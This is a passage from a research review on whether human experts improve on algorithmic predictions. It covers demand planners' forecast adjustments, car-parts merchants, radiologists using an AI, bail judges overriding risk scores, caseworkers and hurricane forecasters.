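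The last three rows of the table matter because an adjustment reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be. Suppose the software forecasts 600 and sales turn out to be 650. Raising the forecast by 50 would have been perfect, and raising it by any amount under 100 would have helped. Raising it by 120, or lowering it at all, would have been worse than leaving it alone.

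Planners were good at choosing which forecasts to change. When they raised a forecast, the software's figure was typically about 10% too low, and the adjusted figure was typically about 9% too high. When they lowered one, it went from 14% too high to 2% too low. So the planners often knew that something would lift sales but overestimated how much. Methods that ask the planner only to report an event, and use a formula to estimate its effect, would address this mistake.

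Larger adjustments were also more reliable. Among the smaller half of upward adjustments, 55% went in the right direction, barely better than chance, compared with 74% among the larger half. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have solid information, such as a signed contract or a confirmed promotion. Small changes are more often tweaks, or hedges based on a rumour.

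It is less clear that small adjustments do harm. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the journal version of the study, says that they often damaged accuracy. But when the researchers cancelled the smaller half of the adjustments in the manufacturers' data set aside for testing, the mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. The time that small adjustments take is probably a better argument against them.

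The researchers also tried halving every adjustment, which is equivalent to averaging the software's forecast with the planner's. On the same test data, this reduced the mean error for upward adjustments from 42.5% to 38.1%, but raised it for downward adjustments from 29.8% to 49.3%. Planners tended to make upward adjustments too large and downward ones too small, so the same correction could not work for both.

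### A retailer with another forecast in mind

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the mean error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin wondered why forecasters at a major company would put so much effort into adjustments that made mediocre forecasts much worse.

The forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is a higher number, rather than predicting sales. For example, they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 because 550 would cover all but the most extreme demand.

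A sensible stock level can be a poor sales forecast. Suppose weekly demand follows a bell curve centred on 500 units, with a standard deviation of 30. A stock of 550 is enough in about 95 weeks out of 100, but as a forecast it is too high in those same weeks. Its average error is 51 units, compared with 24 for a forecast of 500.

This only partly excuses the retailer's forecasters. They called their figures "forecasts", so a colleague could easily mistake them for expected sales. They had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, nor checked whether their adjustments left the shops with too much stock or too little. They were also allowing for promotions, and nobody could tell afterwards how much of a change was for promotions and how much was for safety stock. Their downward adjustments, which had nothing to do with safety stock, reduced the mean error from 41% to 29%.

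Forecasters often seem to confuse a sales forecast with a demand plan. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov in which this confusion led forecasters to overestimate sales. One solution is to ask managers only what they expect to sell and to calculate the order from that. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method of this kind by Flicker (2025), which corrects the bias in a manager's forecast and turns it into a range of possible demand. In eight experiments, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms it was compared with.

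### The same question with 147,000 forecasts

Four companies are a small sample, and each had its own habits. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, collected the public data from six studies, around 147,000 forecasts, and analysed them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though this varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments typically helped, particularly large ones.

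Adjusting can be worthwhile even with a success rate of just over half, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. But the researchers found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, which is more worrying for anyone who employs planners to supply it. The planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales.

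*Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a talk about the same data, gives a large error in the previous forecast as an example of what prompts a change. The software has already used that error, even though it feels like new information to the planner. Exponential smoothing with *α* = 0.2, for example, has already moved the forecast by a fifth of the last error, so a planner who moves it further in the same direction is counting the same evidence twice. The extra change can still be right if the planner knows why the error occurred and expects the cause to last, but otherwise the planner is mostly reacting to random variation.

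The researchers also found that correcting the adjusted forecasts statistically improved them. Planners' mistakes must therefore have been fairly regular, since a formula cannot correct mistakes that follow no pattern.

### Why people adjust without outside information

One cause is that people read patterns into noise. In experiments reviewed in the 2006 working paper, participants changed statistical forecasts even when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw trends in random ups and downs. Lim and O'Connor found in 1995 that people kept doing this even while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

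In a real company, planners can always find a story to explain the pattern they see. Fildes and Goodwin describe a planner who says one month's sales were high because customers stocked up before a price increase. Asked why customers hadn't done the same a year earlier, the planner says that interest rates were high then. Fildes and Goodwin also retell an anecdote from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*. One day in December 2003, US Treasury bond prices rose and then fell half an hour later, and the Bloomberg news channel attributed both changes to the capture of Saddam Hussein.

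Making adjustments can also give planners a feeling of control. Psychologists have found that people who put skill and effort into an activity tend to believe they can influence its result, even when chance determines it. A planner who has spent an hour on a forecast may feel more confident in it than the information justifies.

Optimism would explain why upward adjustments do much worse than downward ones. Planners get much of their information from people in sales and marketing, who designed the promotion and believe in it. The researchers also checked whether planners had predicted the right effect but in the wrong month. If so, a wrong-way adjustment should seldom be followed by another. At the manufacturers, however, 33% of the adjustments made in the month after a wrong-way one also went the wrong way, and for upward adjustments the figure was 43%.

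Some adjustments serve the planner more than the forecast. Many changes in the four companies were so small that they seemed meant to show that someone had done their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come early on the agenda, because by the end people are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. This is an anecdote, but a company could check it against its own records in an afternoon. In Fildes's 1994 study of product managers at a multinational, 92% of the forecasters thought that office politics influenced their forecasts.

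Naive advice weighting also causes needless changes, because a planner who always settles between two figures will change nearly every forecast.

Few planners find out which of their adjustments were worthwhile. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively. Three had software with a field for notes, but the planners filled it in so erratically that they could not use the notes to explain their past adjustments.

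### Two experiments with car parts

More field data would not solve two problems: planners choose which forecasts to adjust, and the records measure accuracy rather than profit. Two experiments at American car parts retailers avoided both problems by randomly choosing whether to use people's changes and by measuring profit, but they reached opposite conclusions.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a tool that picks out poorly selling products for removal from shops. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the tool uses local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The retailer's buyers, called merchants, had been rejecting more than half of its recommendations, and the retailer wanted to know whether they did so out of pride or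 knowledge. For 12 months, it followed their overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report the later experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025). The merchants could change the sales forecast, but an inventory algorithm then used it to decide what to stock. For comparison, the retailer left other products entirely to the automated process.

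| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a product | The forecast given to an inventory algorithm |
| Number of products | More than 30,000 | 17,476 |
| Effect of their changes on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where their changes helped most | Growing products | Products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers |
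| Where their changes did harm | Mature and declining products | Some products with lower margins |

In both experiments, merchants' adjustments helped with new products. In the first, overrides raised the profit on growing products by more than 23%. In the second, the merchants' changes cut the mean squared error for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35, but barely changed it for established products, from 2.26 to 2.25 (the researchers first divided each forecast by the number of shops). A part for a new car has little sales history for the tool to use, but a merchant can ask suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to the dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows early on which parts wear out, and merchants told the researchers that they often talked to suppliers about such things.

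Kesavan and colleagues also examined how the merchants improved the forecasts. If *ε* is the algorithm's error (forecast minus actual demand) and *η* is the merchant's change to the forecast, the variance of the new error is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

Merchants' changes add variance of their own, var(*η*). The forecast improves only if merchants lower the forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low enough to make up for this. The covariance between their changes and the forecast error must therefore be below −½ var(*η*). The changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the error of −2,065, well below the required −1,181, so the variance of the error fell by about 1,768. A merchant who knows something useful but applies it carelessly could make the forecasts worse.

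The merchants' average change was only 0.32 units, so they did not improve the forecasts just by raising or lowering them all. The researchers take this as a sign that the merchants had private information. The merchants could have achieved the same results by reading the sales history better than the algorithm did, but this is less likely because the gains were concentrated in growing products, which have hardly any sales history.

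Growing products cannot explain why the two averages have opposite signs, because they were rare in both experiments and made up only 3% of the total in the second. The difference in tasks is a more promising explanation. In the first experiment, merchants could only keep products that the tool recommended removing. Every override therefore assumed that a product would sell better than the tool predicted, and the four-company study suggests that people's judgment is worst when they adjust optimistically. Merchants also had to accept or reject each removal outright. In the second experiment, they could adjust up or down, and their changes for established products averaged roughly 13% to 17%, so a merchant who was slightly too optimistic caused the algorithm to order slightly too much.

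This would also explain why more frequent intervention did not lead to worse results. Meehl's arithmetic is a reason not to override half of a good model's decisions, and the first group of merchants overrode about that many and lost money. But the second group changed the forecasts of about 80% of established products and made money. Meehl's limit applies to yes-or-no predictions, where each wrong override gets a whole case wrong. Frequent small changes to a number can still help if they are usually in the right direction.

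The type of product and the merchants' incentives are harder to separate. In the second experiment, the top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit, while the merchants' changes lost money on products between the 20th and 40th percentiles. Kesavan and colleagues treat margin as a measure of motivation, arguing that merchants have more reason to take care over a product that earns a lot. Among established products, the merchants did make larger changes to high-margin products than to low-margin ones, and improved profit only on the high-margin products. The first tool, by contrast, sent merchants only poor sellers, where they had less to gain from careful thought. A merchant may also get more complaints about a missing part than about one that sits unsold in a distant shop.

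Neither experiment varied how merchants were paid, so the explanation about incentives remains a guess. A trial that used the same products but gave some merchants a veto and others an editable forecast would show how much the task matters.

The second experiment also shows why accuracy is an imperfect guide to profit. For products from large suppliers, the merchants' changes raised profit without a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. An accuracy measure that counts units treats an error of ten $2 fuses the same as an error of ten $200 alternators, although the alternator error matters much more for profit.

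### What happens when the model is better?

The planners in the four-company study were correcting weak forecasts. The software used variants of exponential smoothing or Focus forecasting, which chooses among simple rules by their recent success. Nobody had tuned the software properly, and in some companies planners fitted the methods to only the last six months of data. On the retailer's unadjusted forecasts, the software had a mean error of 19.3%. Repeating the previous week's sales would have reduced it to 17.5%.

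Part of the planners' gain may therefore have come from correcting forecasts that were visibly wrong, but probably not all of it. When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, their mean error was 26.6%, compared with 46.9% for the software and 41.4% for repeating last month's sales. Still, a company that replaces such software with something better should expect its planners to improve its forecasts less.

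The largest study with a machine-learning model fits this expectation. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined how planners at a European grocery retailer adjusted AI-generated forecasts. The study covered 30 million forecasts, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers work. On average, the adjustments did not make the forecasts more accurate, partly because the planners were again too optimistic. These results are only loosely comparable with those from the four British companies, because groceries sell more steadily than many other goods and the retailers' routines differ. Adjustments by some planners, or for some kinds of event, may still have improved accuracy.

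There is little other evidence with modern baselines. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment with machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. They compared three arrangements, called automation, adjustable automation and augmentation, and argue that the accuracy of each depends on how uncertain demand is and how far ahead the company has to forecast. If they are right, there is no single answer to whether people improve forecasts, even within one firm. Abolghasemi and colleagues (2023) compared people with language models at forecasting retail sales, with and without promotions, and found that the language models were not consistently better than people. Language models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

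Planners may also treat a forecast differently because they know AI produced it. In a study published in 2026, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius examined this through two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional model to an AI-based system. In the laboratory, the label "AI" had no significant effect on its own. At the retailer, planners made larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts than to the old model's. In both settings, poor performance led to larger adjustments, and more so when the forecasts came from AI. In Walton College's account of the research, Aloysius explains that people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

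The laboratory result is the better test of the label because the researchers could change the label without changing the performance. At the retailer, the label changed together with the system, and planners may have made larger adjustments simply because the system was new to them. The reaction to poor performance is better established because it appeared in both settings. This reaction is not always a mistake, since planners lowered forecasts that had been too high, raised those that had been too low, and made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved.

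Aloysius advises planners to adjust a forecast only when they know of a special event that the system has no data on, such as a strike at a supplier, a storm or a competitor that has run out of stock. Disappointment with last month's forecast gives them no such information.

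## Do doctors, judges and caseworkers improve on the model's prediction?

Doctors, judges and caseworkers predict what will happen to one particular person, and they often meet that person or at least have a thick file on them. Compared with demand planners, who rarely meet the customers whose purchases they forecast, they have more chances both to learn something the model lacks and to be misled.

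Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts, express both possibilities in one formula. A risk model predicts *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and earlier convictions. A judge predicts

*g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*),

where *U* is outside information and *ε* is noise, meaning anything that catches the judge's attention but has little to do with the outcome. Their examples of *U* are a gang tattoo and expressions of remorse. Their examples of *ε* include demeanour and fatigue. In a courtroom the two are hard to separate, since a judge learns about remorse largely from demeanour.

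Medicine has clearer examples of *U*. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough, blood and therefore cancer become more likely. A model given only the image has no information about the cough. Likewise, a caseworker on a home visit can see whether there is food in the kitchen and how a child behaves when a parent comes into the room.

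Doctors, judges and caseworkers may not use the extra information they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many more factors. Other studies found that judges who have just decided several cases one way are more likely to decide the next one the other way, as if they expected the outcomes to even out.

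### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested separately how an AI's predictions and a patient's clinical history affect radiologists' judgments. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. They then gave the probability that the patient had each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

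The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that uses only the image. The researchers defined the correct answer by asking five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to estimate the probability of each condition, and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%.

Working alone, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In 85% of random pairs of one patient with a condition and one without it, the AI gives the higher probability to the patient with the condition. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' would have done so in 88% of pairs, so the radiologists' predictions contained some information that the AI's did not.

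The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, because the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when the predictions were visible. They also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

The benefit of the history may be slightly overstated. The five experts had also read the histories, so a radiologist who reads them will tend to agree with the experts, even where the histories mislead everyone. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other definitions of the correct answer, but all of them also relied on radiologists' opinions.

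### How the radiologists weighed the AI's prediction

To find out why a good model had helped so little, Agarwal and colleagues added two weights to the usual rule for combining odds:

log odds with the AI = *b* × evidence in the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds without the AI

The evidence from the AI's prediction is the logarithm of how many times more common that prediction is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. Someone who combined this evidence correctly with their own reading would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI a weight (*b*) of 0.26 and their own reading a weight (*d*) of 0.88, so they relied far too little on the AI compared with their own reading.

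Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, and the AI then makes a prediction that is four times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't. If the two sources are unrelated, the radiologist should raise the probability to 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it only to about 30%.

But the radiologist's own reading and the AI's prediction are related, because both come from the same X-ray, and the formula fitted the data best under the assumption that radiologists overlooked this. If the AI's prediction reflects only a shadow that the radiologist had already noticed, the radiologist still raises their estimate to 30% when it should stay at 20%.

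When an AI and a radiologist use some of the same information, a prediction that would otherwise raise the radiologist's estimate can lower it. Say 10% of patients have a certain condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance, which would be a warning on its own. But the radiologist has already seen a large shadow, and the AI usually gives about 60% to patients who have both such a shadow and the condition. The 30% is therefore reassuring, and the radiologist should lower their estimate. To work this out, the radiologist has to compare the AI's prediction with an expected prediction, as Byun and Wilder describe.

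The table groups the radiologists' readings by what happens when someone treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence. A negative number means that seeing the prediction reduced the average error, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treated as independent, the AI's prediction moves the estimate | Share of readings | Effect on the radiologists' error | Effect if they had combined correctly |
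|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The AI helped a good deal in a quarter of the readings and did a little harm in the rest, so its average effect was very close to zero. It helped when it predicted with near certainty that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range.

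Telling the radiologists about the model did not prevent this. They knew that it used only the X-ray, had looked at 50 examples of its output, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before starting. Such disclosure had helped in Balakrishnan's experiments, where the algorithm lacked one plain fact. But the radiologists and the AI used the same X-ray, and a list of the AI's inputs could not show the radiologists how much of the image they and the AI had interpreted in the same way.

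The radiologists also varied around the average, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will improve. According to a 2026 reanalysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

Agarwal and colleagues also simulated a hospital that uses the AI's prediction to decide who should diagnose each patient. The hospital did best by giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, the hospital would give many more cases to radiologists who see the prediction.

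Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found similar results in their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models. Also, when an experiment shows the person and the AI the same material, the person has little outside information to add, so the average may understate how much a doctor who has talked to the patient can improve on the model's prediction.

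### Scoring a judge when some outcomes are missing

All the radiologists could read the same X-rays, and the researchers had an answer for every one, but many of the outcomes needed to check judges' decisions are missing. In the American courts discussed here, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law allows the judge to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new crime. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done at home, which is the selective labels problem again. Filling the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who have the same record would assume that judges notice nothing beyond the record, which is the point in dispute.

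A better solution uses the fact that many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and that some judges are much more lenient than others. The people a strict judge jails therefore resemble some of those a lenient judge releases, whose outcomes are known. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this to compare judges with a machine-learning model built for the study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model's choices could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or, alternatively, the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky defendants whose latest offence was minor.

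Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges instead of predicting crime, and it made better decisions than the judges did. On balance, then, judges made worse decisions when they departed from their usual habits in individual cases. The researchers concluded that judges were responding to noise as if it were a signal.

Those judges had not seen the model they were compared with. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw a model's recommendation and could override it. The paper compares each judge with the model at the same release rate, because otherwise a judge who is simply stricter than the model's designers could look like a better or worse predictor.

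In an invented example of the method, a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. At the same release rate, the model would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate this group's misconduct rate, the researchers look at what other judges did with it. One judge released 90% of the group, and 13.0% of those released committed misconduct. Another released 96%, and 13.6% of those did. Extending the line through these two points to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 14.0%. The first judge's overrides therefore raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. The real analysis fits the line to data from dozens of judges and repeats the procedure for many score limits. The extrapolation is usually short because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

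Angelova and colleagues applied this to 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large city on the American east coast decided between 2016 and 2020. The model was a simple points score. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the model, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Of the defendants who were actually free, 15.9% committed misconduct, whereas the estimate for all defendants, if the court had released every one of them, is only 14.7%. (The total amount of misconduct would still have risen, because more people would have been free.)

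The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the model. That estimate has a standard error of six percentage points, and the data on each judge are too noisy to identify the six with confidence. When a machine-learning model replaced the points score, the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%. Still, the differences between judges were not just luck, because judges who did well against the model in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of .64 after allowing for noise.

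### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had almost certainly done worse than the model from the rest. Defendants' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher under the first group than under the model, and 1.5 points lower under the rest.

The better judges overrode the model no less often than the others and did not differ from them in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. The only difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This is one significant result among several characteristics tested on 62 people, so it may not hold up elsewhere.

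Both groups also used the recorded facts in nearly the same way. For each group, the researchers built a model that imitated its decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. So the groups differed in how they used information that the points score left out.

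Most of that information was on paper. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report about the defendant, and the hearing was a video call of less than five minutes. Besides the score, the report included the defendant's address and phone number, a full description of the charges, and any warnings from the officer who had prepared it. Weaker judges were more likely than better ones to jail people who had no phone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whom the officer had warned about, even though both facts predicted misconduct.

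Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. One such event was hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while awaiting trial for something else. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Unlike demeanour, this is a source of noise that anyone can identify from the court calendar.

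In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, and the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol measures for the people they released, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. This complicates the comparison with the model, because if treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of these judges' success comes from helping the people they released and only the rest from choosing them well. The model did not recommend treatment or supervision, only whom to release and whether they should check in by phone or in person.

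Judges sometimes make fewer errors than a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used points score, misclassified more defendants than judges working without it. The score was also needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time but made no fewer errors than judges who did not see it.

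### Caseworkers, advisers and hiring managers

Caseworkers have a somewhat better record than judges. When a software fault gave a child maltreatment hotline the wrong risk scores, its staff still caught many of the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2022 study of the same county by Cheng and colleagues. The study found that following the model alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that the workers' judgement reduced it to 9. Many agencies want a smaller gap for its own sake, though it does not necessarily mean better predictions.

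In a randomised trial, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave child-protection workers a model's risk score for some reports of possible maltreatment and withheld it for others. Fewer of the children whose reports came with a score later went to hospital with injuries. This is stronger evidence than most that workers did better with the model than without it, because the trial measured harm to children instead of agreement with a score. It is harder to establish whether they also did better than the model would have done alone, since no agency would let a score decide by itself whether to protect a child.

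Some university advisers also appear to use outside information. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Georgia State University, where a model alerts advisers to students who may be struggling. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on circumstances that the model did not consider.

Hiring managers did less well. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test gave managers a recommendation, which they could ignore. Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, who tended to stay in the job for less time. Their hires should have been better if they were using interviews to find good people the test had missed. Angelova and colleagues write that discretion may have made hiring less accurate. A few exceptions may still have been right, because the result concerns managers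 who made many.

The same paper cites two studies with conflicting evidence on whether doctors have good reasons for departing from guidelines. A 2021 study found that most departures from the guidelines for patients with an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. A 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did. Doctors have a strong incentive to choose well for their own families, so some of those departures probably reflect knowledge that the guidelines leave out.

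### When an override serves another purpose

All these comparisons count an override as a mistake if it worsens the outcome the model predicts. But the professional may have had another goal. A judge may release a father to let him keep his job, knowing that he is a slightly worse risk than another defendant who stays in jail. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

In the simplest case, people depart from the model's prediction because they differ in how serious they consider each kind of error, as with the emergency doctors who admitted nearly every bleeding patient. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by comparing the judge and the model at the same release rate.

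The researchers also tested whether judges were pursuing other aims. To allow for judges who care mainly about violent crime and ignore missed court dates, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the model. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the model, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so trying to treat white and non-white defendants equally does not explain the inaccuracy of the others. To allow for leniency towards certain groups, the researchers compared only defendants of similar age, race, education or seriousness of charge. At least 74% of judges did worse than the model in every group.

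These checks make the objection weak for bail, though they cannot rule out sympathies that the records do not show, such as concern for a sick parent. And the law forbids bail judges to pursue other aims, so a judge who did would still be failing at the assigned task.

The objection is much stronger in sentencing, because the law allows judges to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, and Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores suggested. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but many people also see it as a reason for mercy. A study that counted only new crimes would treat these decisions as errors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than their scores suggested, a difference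 that no legitimate aim of sentencing explains.

College admissions have no single outcome to predict, because a university wants good students but also musicians, future engineers and people from different backgrounds. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's score influenced admissions officers at all, rather than whether the officers improved on the model. Their field experiment used 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

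Researchers trained two models on past admissions decisions, one using one year of data and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a 1-to-10 scale. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. The officers also had recommendation letters, which neither model used.

Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model barely affected decisions, and they can rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But even one point would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that applicants would care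 about.

It also does not show why the officers responded so little. They may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and a 7 the same, which would be sensible when the two models differed by only about 1.5 points on average. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, never as a recommendation.

Professionals may also have private reasons for following a model. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced re-election. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their old habits. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to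 the judge. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, only a judge who followed the recommendation can put some of the blame on it.

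## What is left for people to notice as automated systems take in more information?

The points scores for bail and bleeding patients used so few inputs that a judge or doctor would almost always learn something the scores left out. Newer systems take in much more. A weather model starts from the state of the whole atmosphere, and a language model can read the local newspaper. Once a system uses a fact well, an analyst adds nothing by noticing it too. Hurricane forecasting is a good place to measure how much people can still add, because experienced forecasters review very capable models every six hours and learn the outcome within days.

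### Building the official forecast

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and maximum wind of tropical storms up to five days ahead in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Its forecasters start from many models. Some solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, some apply statistics from past storms, and since 2025 some have been neural networks trained on decades of weather records.

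The newest run of a model is often not ready when forecasters publish. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine for a forecast based on conditions at noon, Universal Time. The forecasters publish at 15:00, but the main American physics model finishes its noon run at about 16:00. They therefore use its 06:00 run, and software shifts the predicted track to start from the storm's observed position at noon. If the old run put the storm 20 miles too far west at noon, the software moves the track about 20 miles east.

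So a formula already makes the most obvious correction for a late observation. The forecaster also has satellite images and aircraft measurements that arrive between noon and 15:00. Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm does not use such live data to work out a storm's current structure. Forecasters can also check a model's starting point. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes meteorologists who lay satellite data over a model's initial state to find where the two disagree, which gives them information from outside the model.

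Much of the remaining work is blending, which takes skill but no outside information, because everything in the blend comes from the models. A formula can do this as well:

blended forecast = *w*₁(*m*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*m*₂ − *b*₂) + …

A corrected consensus subtracts each model's average past error from its forecast, then takes a weighted average of the results. Suppose one model puts the storm 80 miles east of a reference point but usually errs 20 miles to the east, while another puts it 30 miles east and has no bias. The corrected forecasts are 60 and 30 miles east, and with weights of two thirds and one third, the blend is 50 miles east. The National Hurricane Center's corrected consensus, HCCA, follows this general idea. A forecaster relies on experience instead, perhaps favouring a model that handled a similar storm well.

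From 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts in the Atlantic were about as accurate as the best automatic blends. Either the forecasters' extra observations did little to improve the track forecasts, or the formulas made up for lacking those observations by blending the models better.

### A new model in 2025

In 2025 the center used AI models in its live forecasts for the first time, including one from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The table gives the average distance between forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

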